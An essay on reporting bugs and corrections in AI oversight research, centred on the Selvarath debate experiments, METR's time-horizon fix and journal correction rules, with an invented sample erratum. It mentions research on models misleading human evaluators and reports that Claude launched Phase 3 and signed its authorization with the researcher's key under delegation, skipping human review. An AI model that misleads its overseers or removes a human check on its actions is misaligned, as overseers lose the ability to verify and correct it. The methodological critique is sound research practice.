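| Stage | Rise in judge error | Queries | What changed from the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 7.2 points | 1 and 2, averaged | – |
| Re-judging | 3.4 points | A few | Oracle and judging bugs fixed, harness rebuilt |
| Phase 2 | 3.9 points | 2 | New debates with blind openings, a second debater model, four judges |
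| Phase 3 | 3.8 points | 1 | Two judges, a different budget |
| Final phase | 0.77 points | 1 | New worlds and questions, new debaters and oracle, seven judges, a query filter |

Only the first step comes close to isolating the effect of a repair. The estimate fell by 3.8 points at that step, out of 6.4 in total, and the bug replay is evidence that the oracle bugs caused about that much of the fall. There was no visible drop with two later repairs, the blind openings and the attention to mirrored sides, although other changes could have masked a drop. The remaining fall of about 3 points happened between Phase 3 and the final phase, when the team replaced nearly everything except the general idea of the experiment.

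Maiorino interprets the results to mean that the harm is small for strong judges and appeared mostly in weaker ones. The final phase fits this interpretation, since its judges were generally stronger and the effect was smaller, but comparisons within the earlier stages do not. In the pilot table in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, one query raised the 70B judge's error by 6.9 points and the much weaker 8B judge's by 2.8. In Phase 3, the estimate was larger for Qwen3.8, a far bigger model than Llama 3.3 70B. Judge strength may matter, but the questions, the debaters or the oracle could equally have made the effect smaller in the final phase.

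Two judges appear in more than one stage, which allows a closer comparison. For Llama 3.3 70B, the effect of one query fell from 6.9 points in the pilot to 2.3 in Phase 3, after the team fixed the bugs and regenerated the debates. Qwen3.8 judged in both Phase 3 and the final phase, so its one-query result from the final phase, which the team already has, would show how much the effect shrinks when the judge stays the same.

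A new run could separate the causes further by having Llama, one of the earlier judges, decide all 1,070 debates from the final phase. Testing each debate with no queries and with one, in both answer positions, would take 4,280 judgments and cost about $33 at Phase 2 prices, or more with Opus 5.5 as the oracle. If Llama still gained 2 or 3 points from the query, the stronger judges would be the likely reason for the small final effect. If Llama's gain also fell below 1 point, the new debates, the oracle or the filter would be the more likely cause.

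## Reporting a bug and what it did to the result

By November 2026 the Selvarath project had published five estimates of the harm from a few queries, ranging from 0.77 to 7.2 points, and had issued corrections affecting two of them. A reader who finds one of these estimates needs to know what it measured and whether it still stands, so a notice saying only that the team fixed a bug and the conclusions hold would not be enough.

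### What a bug report should contain

The last column of the table shows how far Maiorino's updates on Manifund meet each requirement.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it | What the Selvarath updates gave |
|---|---|---|
| What the code did and what the protocol required | To work out which way the bug pushed the result | An exact account of the recoded "not addressed" replies, but nothing on how the code garbled queries |
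| Which arms, items and dates the bug affected | To find every published number that depends on it | The oracle channel and nearly all queries, without dates |
| How the team found it | To judge what the same check could have missed | A code audit for the pilot, a canary for Phase 2 |
| Estimates before and after, under the same analysis | To separate the repair from a change of measure | 7.2 and 3.4 points, without the judges and budgets behind each |
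| The replay estimate and its uncertainty | To know how much of the effect the bug caused | "Roughly half", with no interval |
| Which claims are withdrawn, weakened or unchanged | To know what can still be cited | Two Phase 2 claims by name, the pilot's only as a group |
| Which analyses the team fixed in advance | To allow for choices made after seeing results | Stated for every phase |
| What remains unrepaired | To avoid treating the new number as final | The debaters' advance knowledge, and later the missing answer order |
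| Code versions and raw logs | To repeat the correction | Fixed versions for Phase 2, a changeable link for the first re-judging plan |

How a team found a bug affects how far the repaired result can be trusted, but teams can easily leave this out of a report. People look harder for mistakes when they dislike a result. A team that expects debate to help, and audits its code only when debate does badly, will mostly find the bugs that hurt debate and miss the ones that help it. Even if every repair were correct, the final estimate would still be too favourable to debate. Both Selvarath corrections came from checks before the next run and weakened the team's claims, which counts in the team's favour.

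The estimates before and after the repair also have to measure the same thing. The updates don't include the judges and budgets used for the pilot's 7.2-point estimate, and the 3.4-point estimate is for "a few oracle calls". If the judges or budgets differ, part of the apparent drop comes from that difference.

The Phase 2 links lead to a numbered version of each file, and Kawasaki used one of those versions to calculate his bounds. The first link to the re-judging plan instead leads to a working branch, so it shows whatever the file contains today. The project's history may still hold the original, but a plan is good evidence of what a team decided in advance only if readers can see the version that existed then.

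### How the Selvarath updates were worded

The Phase 2 erratum is mostly very well worded. The team quoted the two claims they withdrew, "fully pre-registered mirrored result" and "all eligibility gates passed", so anyone with the old report can search for those phrases. The retraction after the pilot was vaguer. It covered "the mechanism conclusions", and readers have to go back to the original post to work out which sentences those were.

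The surviving Phase 2 result is described as "post-hoc robust". "Post-hoc" is accurate because the team designed the reanalysis after it knew the overall result, but "robust" is too generous. It suggests that the result held up under different conditions, when nobody tested the most important one, the opposite answer order. The erratum says that its intervals leave this out, but people repeat labels more often than caveats. "Still positive in a later reanalysis" would have been safer.

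Maiorino often explicitly rules out a more flattering reading. He describes the main re-judging gate as "indeterminate, not passed". He reports that the bug-attribution gate passed by 0.01 points. Readers would have taken the pass as firm if he had left out the margin. The final phase went ahead after triggering its stopping rule, and he calls it "a disclosed continuation after a stop".

Maiorino also discloses that Anthropic's model Claude started Phase 3 while he was away, under a written delegation that covered spending and execution, and generated the authorization signature with his key. The record labels this as delegated approval, not as his own review or signature. Without the disclosure, readers would have assumed that a person had checked the plan before the run. The delegation removed a human check in a project whose previous phase had gone ahead without a step its protocol required,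 though this doesn't make the data wrong. Maiorino doesn't say what Claude verified before starting.

In July, the team had also dropped a human review of how its code sorted the 106 pilot questions into classes. An AI-assisted audit matched the code's classification of all 106 but raised 63 quality flags. The team recorded these as limitations and did not use them to exclude any questions. The update states that no human validated the classes.

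The timing was less good than the wording. The pilot's result was already public, and the team had used it to seek funding, before the audit found the bugs. Phase 2 finished on 11 August and its erratum followed on 21 August, but neither reached Manifund until September, in an update that Maiorino himself calls late. (At least Manifund's readers got the result and the erratum together.)

The last update, in November 2026, lists the project as complete, with a link to the final report, code and data to follow once they are public. Maiorino writes that the draft has been through several rounds of independent review. No version was public at that point, so outsiders could not check the worst-case calculation for the query filter.

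### Correction, retraction or a new paper

*Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets rules for medical journals that explicitly cover coding problems. The journal should publish a correction if the error leaves the direction and implications of the findings intact, but the paper may need retraction if the error invalidates them.

When an honest error changes a paper's conclusions, a corrected version can also replace the original through retraction with republication. The ICMJE passage in European Journal of Therapeutics' *Corrections, Retractions, and Republications* requires that the underlying science still seems valid and that the new version passes review again. It also recommends showing the extent of the changes in an appendix.

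The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on the same decisions. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* presents its advice as an unofficial workflow. Journals issue corrections only for small errors that don't affect the conclusions, and retract papers only when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. When a problem is possible but unproven, a journal can publish an expression of concern, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*.

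By these standards, retraction with republication best fits the Selvarath pilot, because the main effect kept its direction but shrank by about half, and the team withdrew its explanation of the effect. The Phase 2 error needs only a correction, because the estimate stayed positive and the withdrawn claims were about how the team had tested it.

The paper on models that mislead human evaluators is a harder case, because an outside team repaired and reran only part of it. An expression of concern would be the closest match, but the criticism came out as a separate piece, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The critics contacted the original team in June, reported the reply and said which experiments they hadn't rerun. That is about as fair as an outside re-examination can be, but the original paper remains unchanged, and someone who downloads it may never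 hear of the criticism. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier oversight transcripts has the same limitation.

A new paper makes sense when the repaired experiment differs too much from the original for its numbers to replace the old ones, as in the final Selvarath phase, but the old paper still needs a notice about the bug.

ICMJE's passage on coding errors asks whether the conclusions changed, but it doesn't ask authors to measure how much of the original effect the error caused. Checklists for machine-learning papers leave out even more. The 2025 NeurIPS conference checklist asks whether the claims match the results, whether others could reproduce the results and what the error bars cover, but it has no question about bugs. The nearest item asks authors to disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. The answer could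 reveal that a team ran an experiment twice, but it wouldn't explain why.

### Getting the correction to readers

Journals have a routine for linking corrections to papers. According to Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals for journals*, the publisher links each notice and its article to each other and makes the notice free to read. COPE council members, advising on a single case, wrote that a correction should always link to the original. ICMJE says older electronic versions should prominently note that a newer one exists.

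Databases and search services also have to pass the notice on. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from a US standards body, warns that people may keep using retracted work uncritically if it isn't clearly marked. It sets out how to create, transfer and display information about a paper's status. Science Editor notes that it gives responsibilities to several parties, not only the publisher.

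Much debate research appears on blogs, which are mostly outside this system. The Selvarath team says it corrected the pilot's write-ups, and links to a corrected report in its code repository. But a mirrored copy of the original post, *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, has no correction notice and still gives the old table and the explanation the team has since withdrawn. The mirror may be out of date, but someone who finds it through a search can't tell whether it is.

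Authors correcting a published result should put the notice at the top of the original post and include the corrected number, because a bare link is easy to ignore. They can also write to the sites that host copies and to researchers whose later conclusions depend on the result. There are usually few of these researchers, since most citing papers mention a result only in passing.

A revision by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, shows how old figures can stay in circulation even when the correction is well explained. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete half of the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of success rate against task length. Until 3 March 2026, the code included an unintended penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks,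 so there is little data to fix where its curve drops to 50%, and a flatter curve reaches that point later. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The penalty tended to lower weak models' horizons, so it also made progress look somewhat faster than it was. The distortion was modest, since 20% is about a third of one doubling and the confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. But it shifted strong models' horizons all in the same direction, a bias that could not be detected from the intervals.

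METR's account covers most of what a bug report needs: the faulty formula, the date of the repair, the effect on weak and strong models, and a comparison for every model. METR also tested other modelling choices, reasonably suspecting that one mistake might mean there were more. The public tracker, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has only a one-line entry for the correction that doesn't give the size of the change.

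The tracker labels results from METR's two task suites as versions 1.0 and 1.1, which is good practice because it stops readers from mixing them. But the March correction did not get its own version number, so a chart copied in February and one copied in April could both be labeled 1.1 and give different values for the same model. Labeling the corrected series 1.1.1 would have shown readers of either chart that the old and new figures are not comparable.

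### The cost to careful authors

A team that audits its code and reports five problems can easily look worse than a team that never checked. The formal system for corrections and retractions makes this worse. The Council of Science Editors points out that the US National Library of Medicine and other indexers don't distinguish corrections of honest errors from those of misconduct. *Transparency of retracting* (2018), from the European Association of Science Editors, says that most retractions are for misconduct and about 20% are for unintentional errors or flawed methods. Retracting a paper over a bug therefore puts an author in a group where most retractions were for misconduct.

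Retraction with republication is supposed to help, but journals seem to use it rarely. In *Analysis of Indexing Practices of Corrected and Republished Articles*, Marasović, Utrobičić and Marušić searched for such papers in MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, and had 29 from two years to study.

The objection is right about the incentives, but readers who penalise disclosure are making a mistake. Suppose half of all harnesses contain one serious bug, and an audit finds it four times in five. Of 100 teams that audit, 40 will report and repair a bug and 10 will publish with one they missed. Of 100 teams that don't audit, 50 will publish with a bug. Anyone who trusts the second group more because it reported no problems has it backwards. (Real code can contain several bugs, and finding one makes others likelier, so a repaired study isn't necessarily safer than one whose audit found nothing.)

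This helps careful authors only if readers know who audited their code. Conferences could ask all authors which checks they ran and what they found. A blank answer would then count against a paper.

The length of a disclosure can be in proportion to the damage. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* describes its parser bug in one appendix paragraph, which covers the impossible counts that exposed it, the cause and the fix. That is enough for a bug that the researchers fixed before publication. Disclosure sometimes benefits the researcher too. Ballı based a whole paper on his token limit, and Kawasaki contributed an analysis after Maiorino asked for scrutiny.

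### A sample erratum

This example uses invented numbers. The study compared debate with consultancy on the same 500 questions.

> This notice of 20 May corrects version 1, published on 2 April. The protocol requires judges to read all three of the consultant's speeches, but from 4 to 9 March the code left the third speech out of the judge's prompt. This affected 310 of the 500 consultancies and none of the debates. The team found the error during a routine check of logged prompts from both arms against the protocol. Version 1 reported judge error of 14.0% in debates and 21.0% in consultancies, a gap of 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11.2). The team had all the stored speeches judged again with repaired code and repeated the original analysis. Judge error was 14.4% in debates and 17.8% in consultancies, a gap of 3.4 points (−0.6 to 7.4). With the bug restored in the same 310 consultancies,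 error in the consultancy arm was 20.8%, so the bug added 3.0 points (0.8 to 5.2). The other 0.6 points of the 3.6-point fall in the gap may come from chance or from changes in the judge model. The team withdraws the claim that debate cuts judge error by a third. The claim that judges err less after debates is weaker, because the interval now includes zero. The claim that judge error in debates is below 20% is unchanged. The team fixed the re-judging plan before the new run but after seeing the original result. Nine questions with disputed answer keys remain in both arms. The archive contains the code before and after the repair, every prompt and every raw reply.

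The interval around the corrected gap still includes the original 7.0 points, so only the replay shows that the bug mattered. This study would probably qualify for retraction with republication under ICMJE's guidance, because its main result is no longer statistically significant.

### Questions for a reader or reviewer

- Which sentence of the protocol did the code break, and could the bug have affected one arm more than another?
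- Would the team have looked for this bug if the result had gone the other way?
- Do the old and new estimates cover the same judges, questions and conditions, with the same weights?
- Does the bug's share of the effect come from a replay, or only from two runs made at different times?
- Can you find each withdrawn claim in the original text?
- Which decisions did the team make after seeing results, including decisions to continue?
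- What did the team check after it found the first bug?
- Who, or what, approved the corrected run, and what did they verify?
- Does the original page link to the correction, and does the correction link to files that can't change?
- If the paper reports no bugs, did anyone look?
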